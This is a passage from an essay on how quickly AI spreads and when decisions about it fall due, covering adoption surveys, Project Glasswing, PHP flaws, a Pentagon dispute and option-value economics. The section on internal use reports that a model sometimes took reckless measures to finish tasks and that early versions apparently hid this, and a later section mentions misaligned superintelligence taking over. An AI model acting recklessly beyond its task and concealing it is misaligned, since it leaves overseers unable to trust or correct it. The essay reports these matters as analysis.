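Programming is the clearest case of fast adoption. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 31% of respondents at large companies said they were scaling up agents that write software. Among organisations of all sizes, 32% had decided against buying at least one piece of software because they could build it themselves with such agents. It helps that programmers can run the code to see whether it works and undo a mistake before a customer sees it, and that many of them choose their own tools. Bick and colleagues found that people with a lot of autonomy at work tend to use AI more than their tasks would predict.

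Medicine looks slow by comparison, and AI's lack of ability doesn't fully explain it. In 2025 a team that included Microsoft researchers reported a system that correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases, on which 21 doctors averaged 20%. The test was unfair to the doctors, who couldn't look anything up or ask a colleague, as Margondai and colleagues note. But even a much narrower lead would be remarkable for a tool that few patients have encountered. In Ramp's data, a smaller share of businesses pay for AI in health care than in information, finance, manufacturing or retail, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

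On other measures, health care is keeping up with other industries. In the Census Bureau's latest figures, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. In McKinsey's survey, people in health care were among the most likely to report building software with AI instead of buying it, though only 47 of them answered that question. A hospital may use AI freely for rotas and bills but not for decisions about treatment. Bick and colleagues found that AI was used least in manual work and in tasks that involve dealing directly with people. They suggest that liability may limit its use where care or safety is at stake.

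Differences between tasks therefore matter at least as much as differences between industries. This supports the view that adoption spreads decisions out, because a single hospital may need a policy on AI-written letters now and one on AI surgeons much later. It also means an industry's average is a poor guide to when any particular decision will be needed.

### Whether AI shortens its own delays

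All these figures describe AI that mostly helps people with parts of their jobs. Some people who expect rapid change think more capable AI will spread much faster, because it will remove the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, makes this case in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, debated this claim with Narayanan.

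Alexander thinks AI is already spreading fast, and points to heavy use among professionals. One of his figures, that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, was weaker evidence than it looked because the survey covered only doctors who already used such models, as a reader pointed out on the AI Futures Project's blog. Another reader argued that how soon AI agents control real processes matters more than how many people use AI. This reader mentioned still having to sign documents in pen and fax them for people who started using email four decades ago.

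The argument about future AI doesn't depend on these figures. An AI system that could do a whole job might start the way a new employee does, with an account, a manager and a first task. Companies already know how to take on employees, so they would hardly have to change, whereas factory owners had to rebuild their plants around electric motors. AI could also do the integration work. Connecting a new tool to a hospital's old records system can take programmers months, and programming is what AI agents do best. The companies that have built software instead of buying it are early evidence that AI can make integration cheaper.

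An industry can also adopt AI without its old companies changing. If a new insurer with twenty staff and thousands of AI agents can charge half as much, customers will leave the old insurers for it. Cotra can imagine competition pushing companies until human chief executives keep their titles but let AI make all the decisions, because every rival does the same. There are signs of a widening gap between firms. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at younger and more productive firms. According to *From assistance to execution* (2026), the tenth of OpenAI's business customers that use AI most generate 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as typical ones. But a firm can generate a lot of text without winning any customers, and successful firms may use more AI because they can afford it. So far there is little sign that heavy users are driving rivals that are slower to adopt AI out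 of business.

Narayanan replies that AI will have to learn much of a job by doing it in a real organisation, which takes time. An agent that books travel runs into odd cases that its developers never thought of, and customers won't put up with many ruined holidays while it learns. He also stresses that a research assistant that writes a poor report wastes a few minutes, whereas a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing wastes money. This helps to explain why research assistants became useful sooner.

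Liability and regulation, which Narayanan and Kapoor also stress, weaken the comparison with a new employee. A junior doctor fits easily into a hospital partly because the law already settles who may prescribe, who supervises and whom a patient can sue, and none of that is settled for an AI doctor, however capable. A new hospital staffed mostly by AI would need the same licences as existing ones, so it couldn't simply undercut them. Clerical work ranks high in predictions of which jobs AI can help with, but Bick and colleagues find less use there than those predictions imply, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules, or because clerical workers have fewer technical skills. Where rules hold back the use of AI, a more capable model may not change much until the rules change.

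Cotra doubts that developers have to make AI reliable slowly and separately in each industry. She suspects that current systems lack a couple of general abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples, and that AI with these abilities could become dependable in many jobs at about the same time. A system that had practised millions of times on video games and simulations might then need only ten thousand examples of real legal work instead of ten million. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely but concedes that it is logically possible.

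They also ask different questions. In Cotra's view, Narayanan is asking when AI will have reached every job, which depends on the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and courts, while she is asking where the first explosive consequences will appear, and people who misuse AI won't wait for a regulator. Both could be right, since AI might take forty years to transform medicine and still enable a catastrophic crime in three. This is a strong reason not to judge the urgency of every decision by average adoption.

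### Evidence that would tell them apart

Slow adoption outside the AI companies is weaker evidence against Cotra's view than it seems. She worries that these companies will use AI mainly to improve AI, put just enough effort into products to keep investors happy, and turn to the rest of the economy only once their systems are far more capable. In that case, the surveys would look unremarkable for several years, and then the effects would arrive together. Narayanan agreed that he would substantially change his views if AI companies were rapidly trusting their own systems with broad responsibilities, such as leading teams or spending large sums. The fourfold increase in productivity that Anthropic's engineers have reported is a step towards such evidence, but it concerns research and programming, where people expected AI to spread first.

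Cotra also asked Narayanan about a general assistant that worked so well from the start that he would want it to send his emails and book his flights. He agreed that this would be a big shift. He suggested another case, in which developers built a practical skill mostly in a laboratory, such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. If AI learned to do such things well without long experience of real customers, his main reason for expecting delay would be much weaker.

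Firms' forecasts offer a cruder test. If delays in adopting AI are getting shorter, firms that judge by past experience should keep adopting it sooner than they expect. In late 2025, just over 20% of American businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a government working paper. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys between December and May, 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. By early October, 24.6% were. Firms have therefore started to underestimate their adoption slightly, but the gap is too small to show whether the delays are getting shorter, especially since the Bureau counts any use at all.

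A better test would measure how long AI takes to get from a first reliable demonstration to routine use in tasks where adoption is slow, such as medical diagnosis or benefits administration, and compare successive abilities within the same field. If each ability spreads faster than the last while the rules stay the same, AI is removing the obstacles itself, as Alexander and Cotra expect. If adoption jumps only when a legislature changes the liability rules or a regulator issues guidance, Narayanan has identified the real constraint. Researchers could also track time saved per user, which has hardly changed since 2024. A sharp rise would suggest that AI had started to take over whole jobs.

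How fast AI spreads strongly affects how close together decisions fall due. In the invented timeline of four capabilities that arrive a year apart, the decisions triggered by their spread fall due over 24 years. If AI halved every delay between arrival and wide use, those decisions would fall due over less than 12 years.

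## Which decisions arise before a technology has spread

Some decisions have to be made before a technology has spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. Their essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, separates their forecast about jobs from their view of misuse. An attacker can skip the slow steps that delay AI's effects on jobs. For example, a thief using an AI model against a hospital's computers doesn't have to get a budget approved or train staff. They argue that the danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society has prepared.

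### Resilience or restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan's essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised their account of the economy and noted that employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, who had recently seemed vulnerable to automation. But he disagreed about risk. By their account, he objected that every general-purpose technology brings dangers that are hard to foresee from earlier technologies, and that AI is stranger still because its risks can surprise even its developers. Thompson concluded that governments have reason to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the pair's original essay, similarly argues that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but that this is the wrong question to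 ask.

Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, puts the burden on toolmakers instead of wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule out such measures but want a stronger justification for them. They also doubt that restriction would work for long. Nuclear non-proliferation took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was enforceable partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep an AI capability from spreading for longer would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases and keep tightening the rules. The United States once tried to control encryption software with export controls and even a criminal investigation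 of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

Their alternative is resilience, which includes both withstanding harm and adapting to it. When the early internet let 15-year-olds bring down leading shopping sites, companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and got better at distributing repairs, and nobody restricted access to computers in response. Programs that search code for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. They helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. In biology, an attacker with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make each of these harder to get, for example by having DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. These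 measures also help against attackers who don't use AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect resilience to develop by itself. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies have weak defences, and strengthening them requires Congress to find money and many agencies to work together, which American government does badly. A restriction, by contrast, may need only the president's signature. They warn that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience will later be forced into more onerous and less effective measures.

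That warning implies a deadline, because if withholding a model gains a few months at most, as they estimate, a weakly defended hospital has only those months to prepare. So they agree with Thompson that possession of a dangerous ability can make a decision urgent, but disagree about what to decide. An advantage of resilience is that much of the work, such as improving a hospital's security, can start before anyone has built the dangerous model.

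An attacker needs only one model and one badly protected hospital, but defences have to spread to every hospital, each with its own budget and committees. When technology spreads slowly, societies have more time to decide about jobs, but the danger from attacks lasts longer.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. In tests, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It would instead give access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic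 expected other developers to have similar models soon.

One company, Anthropic, decided within six weeks who would get an ability that affected the security of most of the world's computers. No law required it to hold the model back, and Anthropic says its own safety policy didn't either. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of large banks on the day of the announcement to make sure they were taking precautions. Few people outside the project could use the model yet, but the banks already had to decide how to defend themselves against the next one like it.

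The government then had to decide how far access should extend, without a settled procedure for doing so. Around the end of April, the White House opposed a plan to add some 70 organisations, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), but by mid-June Anthropic had opened access to more than 150. On 12 June the White House ordered the company to keep two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. Two days later, more than a hundred executives sent a protest letter arguing that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

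The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days. It was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy officials, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The order was at least easy to correct, since officials could withdraw it in under three weeks. But nothing about the models themselves required officials to decide on 12 June rather than, for example, the week before the models' release.

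The repairs went much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to the company's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they couldn't keep up.

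In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's public records nearly five months after the launch. Anthropic counted 26,153 findings, of which its ledger listed 202 as fixed and its dashboard 421. Even using the higher figure, fixing every finding at the same pace would take about 26 years. This is a crude estimate, because some findings are mistaken and many are minor. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, keeping it from the public gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic supposed, because attackers could already use something as good.

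Organisations that own their code repaired it much faster. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, and that business customers used a generally available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 in three weeks. A company can change its own software as soon as it likes, but an outsider who finds a flaw in a volunteer's project has to persuade the volunteer to fix it, and the volunteer may have a job and a family. Resilience, like adoption, is therefore often slow because it depends on getting other people to change something.

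### PHP: two years, two months, 23 hours

PHP is a programming language that runs on perhaps 70% of websites. In 2024 one of its core developers noticed a flaw. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that somebody suggested an attacker might be able to exploit it, but nobody found a practical way to do so. The small security team drew up several fixes, each of which would have caused problems elsewhere, and spent months without agreeing on one. More urgent problems took priority. Given what the team knew then, the decision could reasonably be postponed.

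In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif found two critical flaws in PHP through a programme that gave open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models. Together with OpenAI and others, they tried to keep the flaws secret until fixes were ready (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). The PHP team planned to publish the fixes on 22 October.

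At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. The team moved the release to 14:00 the next day, 23 hours after the leak, and reserved the right to release it earlier if details came out (Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). The team didn't publish immediately because the organisations that distribute PHP were still packaging the fix, and many users would have had no easy way to install it.

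Website operators then had to decide how to respond. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed. Many sites went offline as a precaution. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the release, so the secrecy had already partly failed. Even so, nobody had reported mass attacks by 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that in November the PHP team released fixes for seven more critical flaws, one of which remained because an October fix was incomplete. Haste may have contributed to the incomplete fix, though unhurried fixes can be incomplete too.

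AI made it much more likely that somebody would soon learn to exploit the existing flaw, and so made a decision that could once wait urgent. The leak brought the release forward by only a day. An acceptable delay can therefore become unacceptable while nobody is reviewing it, and a team that has postponed a decision needs some way to notice. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) asks the companies that depend on PHP to help pay for its security. The foundation blamed the long delay on both the way the team made decisions and its lack of resources. With more money and a clearer procedure, the team might have settled the matter calmly in 2024, which illustrates Kapoor and Narayanan's argument on a small scale.

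### The Pentagon's three days

The Pentagon had had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and states had discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. In early 2026 Anthropic, whose Claude models were already running on the Pentagon's classified networks, sought assurances that the military would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any such restrictions. On Tuesday 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until Friday evening to give way.

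Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The courts took much longer. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

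No new AI capability appeared that Friday. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon said it had no interest in using them for either disputed purpose. If both were right, the two sides could have kept negotiating for months with the contract in force. Hegseth set the deadline, and OpenAI's willingness to sign made it harder for Anthropic to wait him out. Anthropic did lose influence, since a supplier has little say over how the military uses AI once a rival has accepted the military's terms. But that loss resulted from a decision that someone could have made differently.

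The ban was supposed to settle the matter, but a new capability soon created pressure to relax it. By mid-April, about seven weeks into the ban, some agencies wanted to use Mythos Preview, and Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes talks about letting them. Two weeks later, a person quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) attributed the requests for exceptions to a failed negotiation by the Pentagon.

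### A theorem needs only one proof

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results that its AI had produced. The release affected even mathematicians who did not use the AI themselves. They had to decide who would read the results, whether journals should publish them, and what to do about a doctoral student whose thesis problem might now be solved.

How urgent these decisions are depends on who has to make them. AI capability sets the deadline for a student who hopes to be first to prove a theorem, because that chance is gone once someone else proves it. A student on the job market has to apply in the autumn, when most American departments advertise, whatever the field will look like in five years. Departments decide every year how many doctoral students to admit, so they can adjust the number the next year. Journals have almost no deadline, since they commonly take months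 or years over a difficult paper and waiting does not harm a proof.

Mathematics also differs from medicine in how often somebody has to do the work. An AI that reads scans has to read each patient's scan, in each hospital, under each country's rules, whereas a theorem needs only one proof. Similarly, finding one flaw in widely used software affects every computer that runs the software. An AI that does this kind of work can have large effects even if it has only one user.

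### Use inside the companies

AI companies can use their own models before the technology has spread to anyone else. They don't have to sell anything, wait for a buyer to reorganise or, in most cases, ask a regulator. A company can use a new model to do research on the next one within days of the end of training, or before then if staff use early versions.

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic was worried enough about the model to hold a 24-hour review before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before, to get some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The model passed. According to a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, staff then came to use it broadly, often giving it more freedom and checking in less often than with earlier models. On rare occasions it took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and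 early versions appear to have hidden this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only during this later use. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model.

One day was evidently too short to find the most important problems, though a week might not have been enough either, since some appeared only when the model worked for long periods in realistic conditions. Anthropic chose the 24 hours itself, and the model would have been just as capable after the 14-day wait that the company has since decided to try. But such a wait can put the company behind its competitors, and it delays work that staff could have done in the meantime.

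A company's internal use of AI can also shorten the time available for other decisions. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. If a model reached it, a legislature that had expected twelve months before the next generation of models would have six. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold, but it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model and relied partly on the impressions of its own staff. A single company's decision about its internal tools could therefore change everyone else's timetable, and outsiders may not know about the decision until the company publishes something.

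### Cars and scans

In 2005 five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert race organised by the Pentagon's research agency. Nevada passed the first American law on such cars in 2011. California allowed tests without a driver in 2018, and the company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Britain passed an act in 2024 that settled who is legally responsible for a self-driving car, and the government plans to bring it fully into force in 2027. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because the car had no driver. A state law that lets officers issue a notice to the company took effect in July 2026, 21 years after the race.

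Legislators could take their time because driverless cars spread one city at a time, and a taxi in Phoenix doesn't affect the streets of Leeds. When a decision became urgent, it was local. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's permits three weeks later. The state could do this without deciding the future of driverless transport.

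The 21-year figure overstates the delay, though. A vehicle that could cross a desert in 2005 could not have handled San Francisco traffic, so the capability that mattered to a city council arrived much later. The public could first ride in a driverless taxi in 2020, and Californian police got a way to deal with traffic offences by these vehicles about six years after that.

Medical imaging has a similar history. American regulators approved the first software for spotting possible cancers on mammograms in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of the screening mammograms that Medicare paid for. Yet large studies in 2007, 2011 and 2015 found that it did not make their readings more accurate. In January 2020 a team that included Google researchers reported a much better system, which outperformed radiologists in a test. In many European countries two radiologists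 read every mammogram, so health services had to decide whether AI could replace one of them, and they ran trials before deciding. In a Swedish trial of more than 80,000 women, reported in 2023, AI cut the reading work by 44% while finding at least as many cancers. In 2025 Britain announced a trial of nearly 700,000 women.

Some people treated the arrival of the capability as a deadline. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists immediately. A country that had followed this advice would now be short of radiologists, while countries that kept training them could have chosen to train fewer in any year since.

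### Who set the date

| Case | What somebody had to decide | Time before the decision | What set the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, outside use | Who should get the model | Six weeks | Anthropic, expecting rivals to catch up |
| PHP | When to publish the repairs | Two months, cut by a day | The risk of attack, then a leak |
| Pentagon | Whether to drop limits on military use | Three days | The defence secretary |
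| Mathematics | What to do about a thesis problem that AI has solved | None | The AI's proof |
| Mythos Preview, internal use | Whether staff could use it widely | 24 hours | Anthropic |
| Driverless cars | How to penalise traffic offences | About six years of public service | The number of cars on the road |
| Mammograms | Whether AI may replace a second reader | More than five years so far | Health services, through their trials |

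Imagining the same decision a month later is one way to separate the effect of the capability from the effect of people's choices. A month's delay at the Pentagon would have harmed the military very little, since it kept using Claude during the phase-out anyway. Anthropic could have waited a month to use Mythos Preview internally, though it would have lost some of its lead. The PHP team could not safely have waited a month, because people were already attempting attacks. A student whose problem AI has solved would gain nothing by waiting. So in some of these cases the capability left people little choice about when to decide, while in others they chose to hurry or a competitor forced them to.

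Seven chosen cases can show that some important decisions arise before a technology has spread, since one clear example is enough, but not how common such decisions are. The five fast cases made the news because they were dramatic, and nobody writes about an AI system gaining an ability that no one had to respond to. Cars and mammograms are included because they were slow. Even if five of seven randomly drawn cases had been fast, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 29% and 96%. The five also overlap a good deal, since all are American and involve Anthropic or OpenAI. A fairer test would list new capabilities as they arrive, before anyone knows what will follow, and record a year later which of them had forced somebody to decide something by a particular date.

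The overlap is some evidence for the crowding argument. Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum on 24 February, the day its staff received Mythos Preview. That week the company's leaders had to respond to the Pentagon while their staff began working with a model that the company considered unusually risky. Four months later, officials in the same administration were deciding who could use the model's successors. Even in a decade with only a few urgent decisions a year, those decisions could overwhelm people if the same few keep having to make them.

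## What is gained and lost by waiting

A month's delay would have done the Pentagon little harm, but it would have left websites that run on PHP open to attack. Delay can also help, because people may learn something in the meantime that changes their choice. Economists have a method for measuring this benefit, and it helps show where people disagree about forced decisions.

### Choices that nobody can undo

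In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied when a society should develop wild land. A society can't recover a valley once a dam has flooded it, but if it keeps the valley this year, it can still build the dam next year. If people will know more by then about what the dam and the valley are worth, keeping the valley has an extra value, which economists call option value or quasi-option value, that a comparison of average benefits leaves out.

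Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applies the same idea to business. Pindyck's earlier paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, but next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building today is worth $300 on average after paying for the factory. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the firm gives up a year's sales and may never build. The freedom to wait is therefore worth $86. But if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because it would be risking too little money to justify losing a year's sales.

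Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two models are mathematically equivalent. In both, waiting has this extra value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and is still free to act on it. Neither model assumes that people dislike risk, so waiting can have this value even for people who don't mind risk.

Suppose a country can adopt a technical standard for how AI agents identify themselves online, but nobody can change the standard once companies have built their products around it. A sound standard would do the country 100 worth of good, and one with a hidden flaw would do 120 worth of harm. Experts put the chance that the standard is sound at 60%, and a few years of testing would show whether it is.

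- Adopting now: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12
- Waiting, then adopting only a sound standard: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

Adopting now is better than never adopting, but waiting is five times as good as adopting now, and the option value is 48. Less reliable tests would reduce that value. If the tests were right 80% of the time, waiting would yield 38.4 instead of 60, because the country would reject some sound standards and adopt some flawed ones.

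### The chance that somebody else decides first

So far the country has had all the time it wants. Now suppose that another country or a large company may establish its own standard during the tests, and that having to live with that standard would cost the first country 30. Let q be the probability that this happens. Waiting then yields

60 × (1 − q) − 30 × q = 60 − 90q

Waiting yields more than 12 as long as q is below about 0.53. If q is 0.25, waiting yields 37.5, so the country should finish its tests. If q is 0.75, waiting yields −7.5, so the country should adopt the standard now, despite a 40% chance that it is flawed.

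The dispute over forced decisions is largely about q. Two people who agree on every other number in the example can still give opposite advice if they disagree about q. MacAskill and Moorhouse emphasize cases where whoever moves first settles the matter for everyone, and in those cases q is high. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, so they would set q low for most decisions for many years. Advocates of refusal want to lower q by getting rivals to agree to wait.

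The dispute is about the size of the loss as well as q. If the rival's standard would cause a loss of 120 instead of 30, waiting is better only while q is below about 0.27. If it would cause no loss, waiting is better while q is below 0.8. Much of the argument over whether China must be kept from building powerful AI first is about the size of this loss.

Faster AI progress doesn't necessarily raise q, because it may speed up the tests as well as the rival. Suppose the tests take four years and the rival has an even chance of acting in any four-year period:

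| What AI speeds up | Length of the tests | Period in which the rival has an even chance of acting | q | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 4 years | 0.50 | 15 |
| The rival only | 4 years | 2 years | 0.75 | −7.5 |
| Both | 2 years | 2 years | 0.50 | 15 |
| The tests only | 2 years | 4 years | 0.29 | 34 |

If AI doubles the speed of both the threat and the country's learning, the country should still wait, but it has half as long to make its final decision. It has to commit before it knows enough only if the threat speeds up more than the country's learning does, which is a simple example of MacAskill and Moorhouse's asymmetric acceleration.

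A rival's behaviour also depends on what it expects the other side to do. Imagine that two countries both face this choice, and assume that a country that adopts its own standard at once gets its 12 whatever the other does. If each is confident that the other will wait, both wait and can expect 60 each. If each thinks the other is about to act, both rush and get 12. Waiting becomes the better choice once a country is about 47% sure that the other will wait too. An inspection or a hotline that raised each country's confidence from 40% to 60% could therefore allow both to postpone the decision, even with no change in the technology.

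### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that arises even when a society has no rival. While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but knows too little about its effects to tell what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. Early in the 20th century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Congestion and exhaust fumes turned out to be worse, but by then people had chosen their homes and jobs assuming they could drive.

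Millions of households made small decisions about cars that together removed the option of a town without traffic, even though no rival had settled the question. So q has to include the chance that many small decisions will settle a matter, which is harder to notice than a competitor's announcement because it doesn't happen on any particular day.

Waiting helps if people learn about a technology faster than they come to depend on it. This is probably true of AI in hospitals, where adoption is slow. It may not be true of AI companions, because an app can gain millions of teenage users in a year, while a study of how such friendships affect people over five years takes at least that long.

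Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve the problem, and advised people to choose technologies and policies whose mistakes they could correct with little loss. In the example of the standard, if the country could withdraw a flawed standard and lose only 20 instead of 120, adopting now would yield 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52. Waiting would then be better only if q were below about 0.09. A government that can make its first step reversible therefore has much less reason to wait.

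### Learning by trying

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds the dam. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. Information about the price of widgets arrives this way, but information about AI often doesn't, if Narayanan is right that people and systems have to learn much of a job in real organisations. A tax office that waits five years will have better models to choose from, but it may know no more than it does today about how well they work on its own files.

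A trial lets a firm learn without committing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install AI fully, run a small pilot, or wait. Full installation earns money at once, but the firm can't recover the cost, and the installed system may benefit from only part of the later progress in AI. If the firm waits, it spends nothing but learns nothing about its own work. A pilot costs a little and makes any later installation more productive, while still allowing the firm to abandon the idea.

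In one of Tewari's illustrations, the firm expects AI to be 80% better by the time it decides again. If an installed system would capture only a fifth of that improvement, the pilot is worth more (0.117 in the model's units) than waiting (0.014) or full installation (−0.098). If the system would capture four-fifths, because the firm can easily swap one AI model for another, full installation is the best choice, worth 0.358.

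If the firm expects AI to improve by 140% instead of 80%, and its system captures a fifth of the improvement, the pilot's lead over full installation grows from 0.215 to 0.71. Rapid progress is then a reason to commit later, since whatever the firm installs today will soon be out of date, whereas the usual advice is to hurry.

Competition can reverse the result. Tewari's main model leaves rivals out, but an extension subtracts a cost for entering the market late. If that cost is 0.25 whether the firm pilots or waits, then in the first illustration the pilot is worth −0.133, waiting −0.236 and full installation still −0.098. A firm could therefore rationally rush to install a system on which it expects to lose money, because every alternative is worse. The model is theoretical and its figures are made up, and Tewari works for an investment firm that focuses on AI, so it is not evidence of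 what firms actually do.

Public bodies can run pilots too, as Sweden did with AI for reading mammograms. But a pilot doesn't help when even a small trial can't be undone, as with the release of an open-weight model.

### Leaving questions to better advisers

If waiting is worth more when people learn more in the meantime, the prospect of very capable AI advisers is a reason to postpone many decisions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse answer a sceptic who would postpone nearly everything. The sceptic argues that most of the grand challenges will arise only after someone has built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. A misaligned superintelligence would take over and leave people no say in questions such as who owns the asteroids, while an aligned one would handle such questions better than people can today. The sceptic concludes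 that people should work on alignment now and leave the other challenges for later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept the argument for waiting. They agree that someone who screens drug candidates by hand today will achieve little if AI can soon do the same work much faster. They would also postpone most of the preparation for nanotechnology and for technologies that reshape what people want. But they think the argument fails for several kinds of decision.

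Some challenges will come before AI advisers that could help with them. A group might seize control of a country with the help of AI that is capable enough to run a coup but far from superintelligent. That group would then control the wiser AI that came later, and nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. AI that distorts public debate might also arrive before AI that can help a government deal with the problem.

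In other cases, the chance to deal with a challenge passes before the challenge arrives. States are working out norms for autonomous weapons now, and these may influence how many drones they build later. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted almost 60 years. Early precedents matter less if later governments ignore them, and states with a large technological lead could well do so.

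Societies that wait can also miss chances to act, because human processes are slow. Most of the politicians and chief executives in charge when superintelligence arrives will have taken office years before. If they don't understand the issues by then, even a brilliant adviser may not be able to teach them in the few weeks available. Voters and boards who care who holds those posts have to act at the last election or appointment before superintelligence arrives.

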